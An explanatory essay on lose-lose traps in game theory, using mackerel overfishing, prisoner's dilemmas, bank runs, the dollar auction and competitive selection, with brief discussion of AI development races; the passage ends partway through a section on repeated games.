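# Lose-lose traps: how individual choices and feedback loops can make conditions steadily worse for everyone

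## What a lose-lose trap is

A lose-lose trap is a situation with three features. Every party does worse than under an alternative they could reach together. No party gains by changing course alone. And a reinforcing loop, meaning a chain of effects that amplifies a change, makes conditions worse over time. Economists, ecologists and psychologists have studied situations like this since at least the 1950s, in fisheries, pastures, traffic and arms races. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that AI is creating such traps for employers, people who share knowledge, the companies that build AI and public institutions. Those arguments require all three features to be present, but situations often have only some of them.

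North-East Atlantic mackerel are a good first example. The stock swims through the waters of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russian boats catch it in international waters. Each year a scientific body, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), advises how much they can safely catch in total. The governments have failed for years to agree on how to divide that amount, so they set their own quotas, which add up to more than the advised total. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), catches since 2010 have exceeded the advice by 39% on average. The mass of fish old enough to spawn fell from 12.9 million tonnes in 2014 to a forecast 2.7 million in 2025, which is below the lowest level from which the stock has produced plenty of young in the past.

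For 2026, ICES advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes, 70% below its advice for the year before. EU governments accepted the cut in December 2025. That month, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes. In the UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), they noted "with regret" that the six coastal parties still had no arrangement for sharing the stock. French fishing representatives complained that the four countries could overfish and still sell to the EU. The news agency AFP reported that in March 2026, after talks with the neighbouring countries failed, EU ministers replaced the 70% cut with a 48% cut, matching the four countries.

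The shared loss here is the shrinking stock, since a day's fishing brings in less from a small stock than from a large one. The EU tried restraint by itself and dropped it within four months, which shows the lock. There may also be a loop. The fleets caught over a third less in 2024 than in 2014, but ICES estimates that fishing killed adult mackerel at about twice the rate, because so many fewer were left. When quotas fall more slowly than the stock, each year's catch removes a larger share of it and leaves fewer spawners, so the next year's catch removes a larger share still.

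Mackerel are an imperfect example of the feedback loop, though. The number of two-year-old fish joining the stock fell from about 27 billion in 2012 to under 3 billion in 2023, so poor breeding years caused some of the decline, along with fishing. The decline could also be stopped. ICES forecast that the spawning stock would grow by 15.9% between 2026 and 2027 if nobody fished, and by 8.5% even under the four states' inflated total, but would shrink by 2.2% if the fleets repeated their 2025 catch. By October 2026 the stock was back above its critical threshold and ICES had doubled its advised catch, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* (2026). The stock is still close to that threshold, and the Marine Stewardship Council warned in *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck* (2026) that more overfishing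 could undo the gain.

### The terms of the game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for describing the loss and the lock. A *player* is anyone who makes a choice, here a government setting a quota, though it could also be a skipper. A *strategy* is what the player chooses, such as a high or low quota. The *payoff* is everything in the result that the player cares about. For Ireland, it includes this season's landings, coastal jobs and the fish left for later years. The head of a producers' organisation, quoted by the trade site FiskerForum, valued this season's landings at €32 million under the EU's larger quota. When a player seems to act against its own interest, the observer has often left something out of the payoff.

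An *externality* is a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others. If a Norwegian boat lands one more tonne of fish, Norway keeps the whole tonne, but every fleet shares the loss to the breeding stock. The stock is the *shared state*, the condition that all the players depend on and change through their choices. Consumer demand and public knowledge can also be shared states.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A *dominant strategy* meets a stricter condition, because it is best for a player whatever the others do. If a high quota is the dominant strategy for every government, then all of them setting high quotas is a Nash equilibrium. If they would also all do better by all setting lower quotas, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

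The EU's retreat is evidence of a lock, but it doesn't show that a high quota was dominant. Ministers judged the smaller cut better given what the four neighbours were doing. We don't know what they would have done if the neighbours had also accepted 174,357 tonnes, though the EU had adopted the 70% cut before anyone else matched it. If it would have kept that cut once the others joined, its position is closer to an assurance game, in which restraint is best if the others restrain but not otherwise. A promise that everyone believed might then be enough to end the overfishing. Where a high quota is dominant, players have a reason to break the promise even when they believe the others will keep it.

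One outcome is *Pareto-worse* than another if it is worse for at least one party and better for none. In a strict lose-lose case, it is worse for all. This test is hard to meet because parties that jointly limit their catch must still divide it. Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 159,263 in 2011. If the parties divided a limited catch in the old proportions, Iceland would lose nearly everything it has gained, however well the stock recovered. If they used recent proportions, the EU would lose fish it regards as its own. In Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* (2025), the EU industry complained that the four states had given themselves 79.45% of the total, which left too little for the EU's claim from its historical catches. So overfishing is worse for everyone than some ways of dividing a limited catch, but under other divisions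 some parties would be worse off than if overfishing continued, so they have a reason to hold out.

### Two baselines

"Worse off" can mean worse than the starting situation or worse than the best outcome the parties could reach together. The definition of a lose-lose trap uses the second meaning, so a party can be well ahead of where it started and still count as worse off.

Iceland is again the awkward example. In 2024, after ten years of decline in the stock, it still caught 89,614 tonnes, about 250 times its catch of 2005. An Icelandic minister could truthfully say that the scramble for mackerel had left the country better off. Without contradicting the minister, a biologist could reply, perhaps just as truthfully, that a decade of agreed quotas would have left it better off still.

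Each baseline has a weakness. Comparisons with the starting situation depend heavily on the date chosen. By 2025, the spawning stock had lost nearly four fifths of its 2014 mass, but it was larger than in 2002, when ICES puts it at 2.3 million tonnes. The joint outcome is harder to determine because it hasn't happened and has to be estimated.

The standard economic account of that missing outcome goes back to Gordon (1954), *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. Gordon argued that most of what people call overexploitation in fisheries reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent is the surplus left after all costs, including what the boats and crews could have earned doing something else. Where anyone may fish, new boats keep coming until the surplus is gone. Each skipper then makes about what he would make in another trade. He need be no poorer than he was before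 he took up fishing, but the surplus that one careful owner could have drawn from the same water is lost.

Many disputes over whether some change has hurt "everyone" depend on whether people are compared with where they started or with where they could have been had they acted together. Evidence that people are richer than they were twenty years ago is relevant only to the first comparison. A reinforcing loop can eventually make the distinction matter less, because if conditions keep worsening for long enough, even a party that gained at first ends up below its starting point.

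### Positive and negative feedback

In everyday speech, a "negative feedback loop" is a vicious circle. Engineers use the phrase to mean nearly the opposite, and people often confuse the two meanings.

*Social Traps* (Platt, 1973) gives the example of a railway that loses some passengers to cars. The service deteriorates, so more passengers leave, until the trains are empty and the roads are full of drivers who would rather be on a train. This is called *positive* feedback because the loop reinforces the initial change, so a loss of passengers leads to further losses. The term applies whether or not anyone likes the result. If more passengers paid for better trains, which then attracted more passengers, that would also be positive feedback.

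Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when a room cools. Because "negative" can also mean "harmful", it is clearer to call feedback that amplifies a change a *reinforcing loop* and feedback that counteracts it a *balancing loop*. Most real situations contain both. A fishery has a balancing loop because, when fish become scarce, each tonne takes more fuel and time to catch, so some boats stay in port and the pressure on the stock eases. Finding a reinforcing loop is therefore not enough to tell whether conditions will keep getting worse. That depends on the balancing loops and on the loop gain, which is the size of the change that returns after one trip round the loop, divided by the size of the change that began it.

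### Neighbouring situations

In a zero-sum contest, whatever one party gains, the others lose. Dividing a fixed quota is zero-sum, because another percentage point for Norway is a point less for somebody else. The number of fish in the sea is not, because every party can lose or gain by it together. The mackerel talks involve both, which may explain why the six coastal parties agreed in October 2026 on a total quota for 2027 in line with the scientific advice but could not agree on the shares, as Fishnews reported in *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту* (2026).

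A fight over a fixed prize can also become a lose-lose situation once we count what the competitors use up in fighting. One example, from the AI safety research website the Alignment Forum, is scientists who compete for grants by spending ever more time on their applications. The total funding stays the same, so as a group they get no more money and have less time for science. A scientist who opted out would soon lose their job to one who hadn't.

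In a lose-lose trap, a better outcome exists, but several parties have to act together to reach it. This differs from a no-win position, in which one person has only bad options. For example, a chess player in *zugzwang* has to move, and any move makes the position worse.

The situation most easily mistaken for a lose-lose trap is a bad equilibrium that doesn't get worse. Second Renaissance's *Multipolar trap* quotes an extreme example invented by the essayist Scott Alexander. In an imaginary country, custom requires all citizens to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and to unite to kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rule. Everybody suffers from the custom and hates it, but nobody can safely stop. It isn't a lose-lose trap, because no feedback loop makes conditions worse over time. Reform there would be about as hard next year as it is now, whereas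 delay can make reform harder when shared conditions are getting worse.

### Where the names come from

Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade, tragedy, and the commons*, point out that Gordon had worked out the problem of open access fourteen years before the ecologist Garrett Hardin made it widely known. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, asked readers to picture a pasture open to all, where each herdsman adds cattle because the gain is his own and the damage to the grass falls on everyone. Whether the herdsmen's choices are destructive depends on the conditions they share. Retellings tend to omit Hardin's point that the arrangement may work well enough for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals down, and that ruin comes only after life has become secure.

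Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's version influential but "conceptually flawed". He objects to its emphasis on coercive policies and prefers older economic work on property rights, including Gordon's. Platt thought Hardin had portrayed the New England cattle owners as "a good deal more stupid than they actually were", since people have found many ways to ration scarce things, from fishing licences to ticket sales.

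Platt introduced the term "social trap" in a 1972 lecture to American psychologists. He drew on work with an economist, a game theorist and a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, which started from B. F. Skinner's finding that quick consequences shape behaviour more than slow ones. Platt described a social trap as a situation in which a reward that comes soon, or comes to one person, draws people into behaviour that is harmful later or harmful to the group. He called the reverse a social fence, in which a small immediate inconvenience keeps people from doing something that would benefit them all. His example is a mattress that falls off a car on a holiday road. Traffic backs up for miles, but no driver gets out to move the mattress, because those who reach it have already waited long enough and those who have passed it no longer care.

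Platt's category is much wider than the lose-lose trap. It includes the lone smoker, whose trap involves no other players, and it doesn't require conditions to keep getting worse. But Platt did separate out the cases where they do. He borrowed Adam Smith's "invisible hand" for competition that settles around a stable value. He added an "invisible fist" for competition that moves further and further from that value, as with the railway, and an "invisible chain" for people who keep one another in a damaging routine, such as a couple who have the same quarrel every week.

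One of his cases shows how steps that each make sense can lead to a loss. A host auctions a dollar. The two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the higher bidder gets the dollar. Someone who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the rival gives up. The rival then faces a similar choice. In one trial with play money, the bidding reached $4.

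The term "multipolar trap" came later, from Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander described competitions in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing some other value, which forces the rest to do the same until that value eventually disappears. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold the process back, but he expected technology to weaken all three. Second Renaissance objects that the term seems to add nothing to "collective action problem", the usual name for cases where individual interest defeats a common one. That seems right for the electric-shock country. Alexander's general description does add the idea that conditions get steadily worse as competitors give up one value after another, but the term covers both static and worsening cases.

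The same looseness has carried over into writing about AI. The AI Safety Book's *Game Theory* chapter explains that a race to build AI might continue even if every participant agreed that it risked catastrophe, because a Nash equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than they need be. This accounts for why the participants lose and why they stay stuck, but the equilibrium alone doesn't provide the feedback loop needed to claim that the race must also get steadily worse.

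## How sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off

A game with only two players and no feedback loop can have both a shared loss and a lock. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence, and if neither does, both get a short one for a firearms offence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker made up the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

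The same game can describe fishing. Suppose countries A and B share a fish stock, and each sets either a low or a high quota. The numbers below are payoffs, so higher is better.

| | B sets a low quota | B sets a high quota |
|---|---|---|
| A sets a low quota | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A sets a high quota | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B sets a low quota, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by setting a high one. If B sets a high quota, A gets 0 with a low quota and 1 with a high one. A high quota is better for A either way, so it is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so B also sets a high quota. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by setting low quotas.

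The loss comes from the externality, not from a miscalculation by either country. When A switches from a low quota to a high one, it gains 1 or 2, depending on B's quota, but B loses 3 or 4. When both switch, each loses more from the other's choice than it gains from its own.

### From two players to many

Suppose N people share the benefits of a common project. Each can give up c to create a benefit b, which everyone shares equally. A contributor gets back only b/N, so contributing leaves that person worse off whenever c is more than b/N. If everyone contributes, each gets b and gives up c, so everyone is better off than if nobody contributed whenever c is less than b. The dilemma exists when c lies between b/N and b.

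Take a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and ten people. Each contribution then gives everybody 0.3.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | -0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2 | – |

If all ten people contribute, each gains 2. If nobody does, each gains 0. A lone contributor pays 1 and gets 0.3 back, a loss of 0.7. If the other nine have contributed, the tenth person gains 2 by contributing too, or 2.7 by keeping the money. Contributing costs a person 0.7 whatever the others do.

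The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the many-player version of the dilemma in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He considered choices between two options where each person's result depends on how many others choose each one. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later reduced the definition to two conditions in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). When m people cooperate, a defector gets D(m) and a cooperator gets C(m). First, D(m) is always greater than C(m+1), so a person does better by defecting than by becoming one more cooperator. Second, C(N) is greater than D(0), so all N people do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

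Schelling also asked how many people have to cooperate before they gain from it, even if everyone else free-rides. In the example it takes four, who each get 0.2 instead of the 0 they would get if nobody contributed. They may resent the other six, who get 1.2, and any of the four could still gain 0.7 by dropping out. But if four people could make a binding agreement to contribute, they would gain without waiting for the rest to join.

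As N grows, a contributor gets back less from their own contribution. With two people, paying 1 brings back 1.5, so there is no dilemma. With three, a contributor breaks even. The loss is 0.25 with four people, 0.7 with ten and 0.997 with a thousand. It can never exceed 1, so beyond a few dozen people the temptation to hold back barely increases. But the number of people who must contribute for contributors to come out ahead keeps growing, from 34 in a group of a hundred to 334 in a group of a thousand.

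This result depends on dividing a fixed benefit among more people. Schelling contrasted it with a lighthouse, which can be worth as much to each ship no matter how many others use it. If each contribution gave everybody 0.3 regardless of N, four contributors would always be enough to gain from contributing, and a thousand people who failed to contribute would each miss out on 299. In his whaling example, no number of restrained crews can gain by holding back if enough others hunt without limit. Mackerel fishing is more like whaling, because one fleet can catch the fish that another leaves.

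People also cooperate more than you would expect from the payoffs alone. Dawes described an experiment he ran with two colleagues on groups of eight. Each person received $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected, but could always make $8 more by defecting. In groups that couldn't talk, 30% of people cooperated. The rate was 32% in groups that talked for ten minutes about an unrelated topic, and 72% in groups that could discuss the dilemma itself. Those who cooperated presumably cared about something besides the money.

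It's hard to know how far this carries over to millions of strangers. In another experiment that Dawes reviewed, cooperation fell as groups grew from three to six to nine people, even though researchers kept the payoffs the same. He called the experiments "lousy simulations" of the large dilemmas that worried people most.

### Dasdan's five conditions

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, used this theory to explain why long working hours persist and why AI developers don't slow down. It is a single-author working paper from December 2025, which Dasdan labels preliminary. He argues that a situation is a "structural tragedy" if and only if it meets five conditions:

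1. Several players choose independently, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each can either cooperate or defect, and defecting harms the others.
3. Defecting is dominant.
4. Every player would prefer universal cooperation to universal defection.
5. Enforcement is difficult, because no authority exists, nobody can check compliance at a reasonable cost, or promises aren't credible.

The first four conditions largely restate the many-player prisoner's dilemma. The condition on enforcement is a useful addition because players who can sign a binding contract can escape the dilemma.

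Dasdan says that ten cases, including overgrazing, climate change, bank runs and AI governance, meet all five conditions for a structural tragedy. But a bank run doesn't qualify by his own test, because withdrawing money isn't dominant. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in a sound bank has no need to withdraw. Dasdan himself writes that a depositor benefits from withdrawing "if others might withdraw", and his proof states that, without dominance, universal cooperation can be an equilibrium.

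Hockey helmets are also a doubtful example. Dasdan says that each player is better off without one whatever the others do. But Schelling opened his article with a 1969 *Newsweek* report in which a player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He might have worn one if the others had. Some players did think helmets would put them at a disadvantage, so players on the same rink may have had different incentives.

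A situation can meet all five conditions without getting worse over time. If ten people each refuse to pay 1 towards a shared benefit, they get 0 this year and 0 next year. Dasdan mentions "self-reinforcing spirals" when he grades how severe the harm to others can be, but none of the five conditions requires one.

He also proposes a "Tragedy Index" for comparing cases. He grades each of the five conditions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000), multiplies the numbers and takes the fifth root. Climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs each score 1,000. The governance of transformative AI, meaning systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence, scores 3,981. That is about four times as high, though he describes AI's difficulty in the abstract as "orders-of-magnitude greater".

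Even that ratio depends on the scale. AI's grades are three steps higher in total than those for climate change, and Dasdan made each step a factor of ten, which he calls "somewhat arbitrary". If each step were a factor of two, AI would score only about 1.5 times as high. He also scores an absent condition as zero, which makes the whole index zero. Since withdrawal isn't a dominant strategy in a bank run, bank runs should score 0 rather than 1,000. The index records one person's judgements and doesn't measure how hard coordination is.

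### When an outcome isn't lose-lose

A dominant strategy doesn't always leave everyone worse off. Suppose each country in the fishing table got 1 when both set low quotas and 3 when both set high ones, with the other payoffs unchanged. High quotas would still be dominant, but both countries would do better than if both had set low ones. Game theorists call this game deadlock.

Sometimes one player wins. Dasdan recognises that an AI developer who expects to come first may prefer racing to restraint. He replies that nobody knows who will win, that a lead may be temporary, and that a catastrophe would hurt the winner too.

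Uncertainty about who will win doesn't by itself make a race worse for everyone. Suppose ten companies would get 2 each by holding back, or could race with equal chances of winning a single prize, with nothing for the losers. If the prize is worth 10, racing brings an average of 1, so a company that goes by the average prefers to hold back. If the prize is worth 30, the average is 3, and they would all rather race. Even with the smaller prize, the winner gets 10, which is more than it would have got by holding back. Dasdan's case therefore depends mainly on the risk of catastrophe, and he concedes that the case is weaker if developers discount that risk.

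People outside the game may also gain from a lose-lose outcome. When two robbers confess, they lose by their own standards, but the public may be better off. Schelling pointed out that the people who overcome such a dilemma may be racketeers enforcing silence or companies organising a monopoly. Dasdan argues that firms and workers would all do better if firms used higher productivity to shorten working hours instead of expanding output. He leaves out what consumers gain from lower prices, noting that workers and consumers are largely the same people, but pensioners get the cheaper goods and have no working hours to cut.

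In other cases one party's loss is simply another's gain. Dawes used this point to correct Hardin's account of the common pasture, in which the herdsman who adds an animal gains 1 and the loss spread over everyone also totals 1. These would cancel out, whereas a dilemma requires the loss to be larger than the gain. In Dawes's example, ten herdsmen each graze one 1,000-pound bull. When one of them adds a second bull, the weight of every bull falls to 900 pounds. He now has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the other nine herdsmen lose 900 pounds between them, so the pasture supports 100 pounds less in total.

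If the eleven bulls had weighed about 909 pounds each, the total would have stayed at 10,000. The herdsman who added a bull would have gained 818 pounds, all of it from the other herdsmen. They would have had good reason to complain, but the result would have been a transfer rather than a shared loss. If all ten had then owned a second bull and the total had still held, each would have had two 500-pound bulls, the same 1,000 pounds he started with.

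Finally, the better alternative may never have been available. Cooperation often needs inspectors, courts or rewards, and somebody has to pay for them. Dawes gave the example of a collective farm that uses part of a worker's output to pay a police agent to stop the worker selling produce privately. The agent could have been farming too. In the ten-person example, universal contribution is worth 2 to each person. If enforcing it cost 2.5 each, everyone would end up with -0.5 and would be better off without enforcement.

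This creates a difficulty for Dasdan's framework. The harder cooperation is to enforce, the more firmly his fifth condition holds, but the less sense it makes to say the players missed an outcome they could have reached. For transformative AI he grades enforcement as "structurally impossible", although he writes elsewhere that his framework shows only that coordination is difficult. If enforcement were impossible, universal restraint wouldn't be a fair comparison, because players with a dominant reason to defect couldn't have kept to it. The relevant comparison is with the best agreement they could have kept, after subtracting whatever they would have had to give up to keep it.

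## Why no one can change course alone

People who say they can't change course usually mean that changing would leave them worse off. The EU could have kept its 70% cut in the mackerel catch, but ministers weren't willing to leave fish for other fleets. In the ten-person example, anyone can contribute at any time, but they lose 0.7 by doing so.

The difference matters because some people accept the loss, as 30% did in Dawes's experiment even when they couldn't talk to one another. "I had no choice" is also a convenient excuse. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander describes a factory owner who might like to pay his workers more but can't, because cheaper rivals would put him out of business. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, offers the simpler explanation that real sweatshop owners don't seem to care much about their workers. If that's right, the owners are doing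 what they prefer, and coordination isn't the problem.

A party is locked into its choice when it would lose by holding back alone. The reason can be the payoffs, what the party expects others to do, what it has already spent, or rivals who would replace it if it held back.

### Dominance

In an older essay that Nintil quotes, Alexander describes a case where restraint leaves a participant worse off whatever the others do. A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when they all pollute, none of them earns anything. Filtering its waste would cost each farm $300 a month, so if they all did it, each would earn $700.

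An owner who runs a filter pays $300 and gets back $1 in cleaner water. If the other 999 owners run filters, he earns $700 with one and $999 without. If none of them do, he loses $299 with one and breaks even without. The filter leaves him $299 worse off either way, so knowing what the others will do wouldn't change his choice. In Alexander's story the owners sign a pact to run filters, but one disconnects his and makes $999, and others then do the same.

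A fine of $300 a month for polluting would make the filter the better choice by $1, again whatever the others did. A binding contract among some of the owners could also work, as in Schelling's analysis. With k filters running, each owner who has one earns k − 300 dollars a month. If 301 owners signed, they would each make $1 a month, while the other 699 would each make $301 without running one.

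### Expectations

Sometimes a party would hold back if it could be sure that the others would too. In the earlier fishing table, a country that set a high quota while the other set a low one got 5. Suppose foreign buyers now boycott any country that does this, which reduces its payoff to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B sets a low quota | B sets a high quota |
|---|---|---|
| A sets a low quota | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
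| A sets a high quota | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now does best by matching B. Two low quotas are a Nash equilibrium, and so are two high ones. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

A's best choice depends on how likely B is to set a low quota. If that probability is p, a low quota brings A 3p on average, and a high one brings 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. The low quota is better when p is above one half. If holding back alone brought A −3 instead of 0, p would have to be above 0.8. So two countries can both prefer that both quotas be low and still set high ones, because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

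A bank run has the same structure with many more players. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, modelled a healthy bank whose investments pay well only if held to the end, but whose depositors can withdraw at any time. To put numbers on their model, suppose 100 people deposit 1 each. Each 1 the bank invests returns 2 if held to the end, but only 1 if sold early. The bank promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left. Twenty people turn out to need their money early.

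| Number who withdraw early | Each of them gets | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 60 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 70 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.25 for the first 80, 0 for the rest | – |

The other 80 people do better by waiting if they expect fewer than 60 withdrawals, and by running if they expect more. If everyone runs, depositors get 1 on average, with one chance in five of getting nothing. If they had invested the money themselves, they would have had 1 for certain if they needed it early and 2 if they didn't. A run therefore leaves them worse off than if they had all kept calm or had never used the bank.

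In the model, a change in what depositors expect is enough to start a run, even without bad news about the bank. Diamond and Dybvig thought almost anything could cause such a change. Because runs depend on expectations, a guarantee that people believe can prevent one. If the government insures deposits, nobody gains by being first in the queue. A bank that knows how many people really need their money can also promise to stop paying out after that number, so those who wait know there will be something left.

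Trust can't save a bank whose investments have gone bad. If the investments return 1 instead of 2, people who wait get about 0.94 even when only 20 others withdraw, while those who withdraw at once get 1.25. Each person then does better by withdrawing, whatever the others do, although the queue outside looks the same as in a run on a sound bank.

In the country where everybody must give themselves electric shocks, expectations also keep the custom going, since each citizen would stop if the others did. Nintil argues that the custom wouldn't last. Someone would complain about it at dinner, relatives wouldn't kill one another for agreeing, and the agreement would spread from family to family through private conversations. This argument relies on family loyalty, which Alexander's rules left out, and the first person to misjudge a relative would die. Still, it shows that people in an assurance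 game can start to change course with a small group they trust.

### Past commitment

Platt's auction of a dollar, in which the runner-up also has to pay, is known as the dollar auction. The economist Martin Shubik published it in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). According to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), he recommended playing it with a large crowd at a party, when spirits were high. He reported that total payments of three to five dollars for the dollar were not uncommon.

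Suppose A has bid 20 cents and B has bid 25. If A stops, he loses 20 cents. If he bids 30 and B stops, he gains 70. B then faces much the same choice. At 50 and 55 cents the host is already making a profit, and above a dollar even the winner loses money. The decision stays the same past a dollar because the earlier bids are gone either way. At 20 cents, 95 cents or $4.95, the person who is behind has to decide whether to pay 10 cents more for a chance at a dollar, which is worth doing if he thinks the other is more than 10% likely to stop.

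A bidder can get into this position without the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on to justify money already spent. Even someone who ignores the past has a reason to raise, because after their earlier bids they can get the dollar for only 10 cents more, whereas a newcomer would have to pay the full price.

Game theorists disagree about whether rational people would get this far. In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, O'Neill (1986) worked out that if two players have $2.50 each and can't make threats or deals, the first should open with a bid of 60 cents and the other should not bid. He concluded that the auction is "not innately a trap" and exploits some irrationality in the bidders.

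You can find the 60 cents by working backwards. Nobody can beat a bid of $2.50. A player who has bid $1.55 can reach it by adding 95 cents, which is worth paying for a dollar. A rival who has bid less than $1.55 would have to add at least a dollar, so he gives up. Whoever reaches $1.55 first therefore wins. A player who has bid 60 cents can reach $1.55 by adding 95 cents, but a rival who has bid nothing would have to pay $1.55. The rival stays out, and the first player makes 40 cents.

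This depends on each player knowing exactly how much the other can spend. If each has $2.00, the same reasoning gives an opening bid of 10 cents. Guests at a party are unlikely to know what is in each other's wallets, and governments in an arms race may not know how much their rivals can spend either.

Later work made escalation look less foolish. *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations* (Leininger, 1989) confirmed that rational players shouldn't bid against each other in the version with fixed steps, but found equilibria with escalating bids in a more general version. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (Lescanne and Perrinel, 2018) removed the spending limit and used proof-checking software to verify its results. It showed that continuing to bid is rational if you expect the other player always to stop, and stopping is rational if you expect them never to stop. But the bidding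 climbs only if each player expects the other to stop, and at least one of them must be wrong.

Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, blamed this kind of failure to coordinate. They found many equilibria, including some in which nobody challenges the first bid, but none in which the host collects more than a dollar on average. Their *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (2022) describes an equilibrium in which two rivals keep going and the one behind raises with probability 1 − 2d/v, where d is the size of a step and v is the value of the prize. With five-cent steps and a dollar prize, that probability is 0.9. Each raise costs 10 cents and brings a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar, so on average the bidder neither gains nor loses by raising.

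In that equilibrium, bidding sometimes escalates by chance. Starting from bids of 5 and 10 cents, the two bidders would together pay more than $3 in about one auction in twenty. That is hard to reconcile with Shubik's description of such totals as "not uncommon", though he was recalling parties rather than reporting an experiment. Some of his guests were probably bidding out of excitement or spite.

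The best time to escape is before the second bid. After that, the bidders can agree to stop and split the dollar, if they trust each other to keep the deal. One of them can also quit, which makes him the loser but saves them both money.

### Selection

Dominance, expectations and past commitment all work through people's decisions, but selection can work even if nobody changes their mind. Alexander imagines rats on an island where some make art and others spend that time looking for food. When food runs short, the artists die at a slightly higher rate than the other rats in each generation, until there are no artists left.

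The same can happen to firms. Suppose one firm in a hundred equal ones cuts corners and grows 10% a year relative to the rest. After about 48 years it is as big as the other 99 put together. If its advantage is 50% a year, it takes about 11 years. This happens even though the other 99 never cut corners, so persuading them not to doesn't help.

Alexander concludes from cases like these that competitors give up one value after another to gain an advantage, which disappears once everyone has made the same sacrifice.

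He knew that competition often protects customers and workers. A coffee plantation will lose its American customers if its quality falls too far, and its Ethiopian workers if its wages do. But he thought this protection was fragile. Growers will use a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill if the customers don't know why they are ill. Wages will fall if a baby boom produces five applicants for every job, and workers will lose their protection altogether if a robot can pick the coffee.

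In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered Alexander's examples by pointing out that poisons don't keep getting into the coffee, most families still have lives outside work, most employers pay more than the minimum wage and most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on defence. He thought Alexander had treated competition as nearly perfect, with many sellers of identical goods, free entry and fully informed buyers. The next post in the series, *Perfect Competition*, accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what competitors compete on, but concludes that real competition is imperfect because other valuable things survive.

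That leaves firms some room to hold back, and doing so sometimes gives them an advantage. Nintil points out that an employer who demands very long hours will run out of people willing to work them, and must then offer different conditions or stop growing. Rivals can also stop competing, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did when they merged in 2000. Until then, many of PayPal's staff had been working 100-hour weeks to beat X.com. The merger may have been worse for customers, as truces between competitors can be.

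Robin Hanson argues more broadly in Overcoming Bias' *Earth A Status Report* that living things have competed for four billion years without destroying all value, and that Alexander offers no proof that future competition will destroy it. But Hanson accepts that competition will change what our descendants value, and Alexander would probably count some of those changes as losses.

The replies are convincing about the present, but they don't settle whether the protections will last, which was Alexander's main worry. His pesticide example suggests that restraint can survive only if customers, staff or partners can see it, care about it and are able to leave firms that don't practice it. A firm that avoids a poison nobody can detect has higher costs but gets no credit for its restraint.

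### Repeated play

The main objection to this is that people usually deal with each other more than once. A country that overfishes this year will face the same neighbours next year, and they can retaliate. Nintil argues that one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare and that intelligent players tend to cooperate in repeated ones.

The *folk theorem* supports part of this. If a game goes on indefinitely and the players care enough about the future, any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives every player more than they could secure for themselves if the others tried to hurt them.

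In a simple strategy called *grim trigger*, you cooperate until the other player defects, and then you defect forever. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. In the original fishing table these are 5, 3 and 1. Let w be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. w is below 1 because people are impatient and there may not be a next round.

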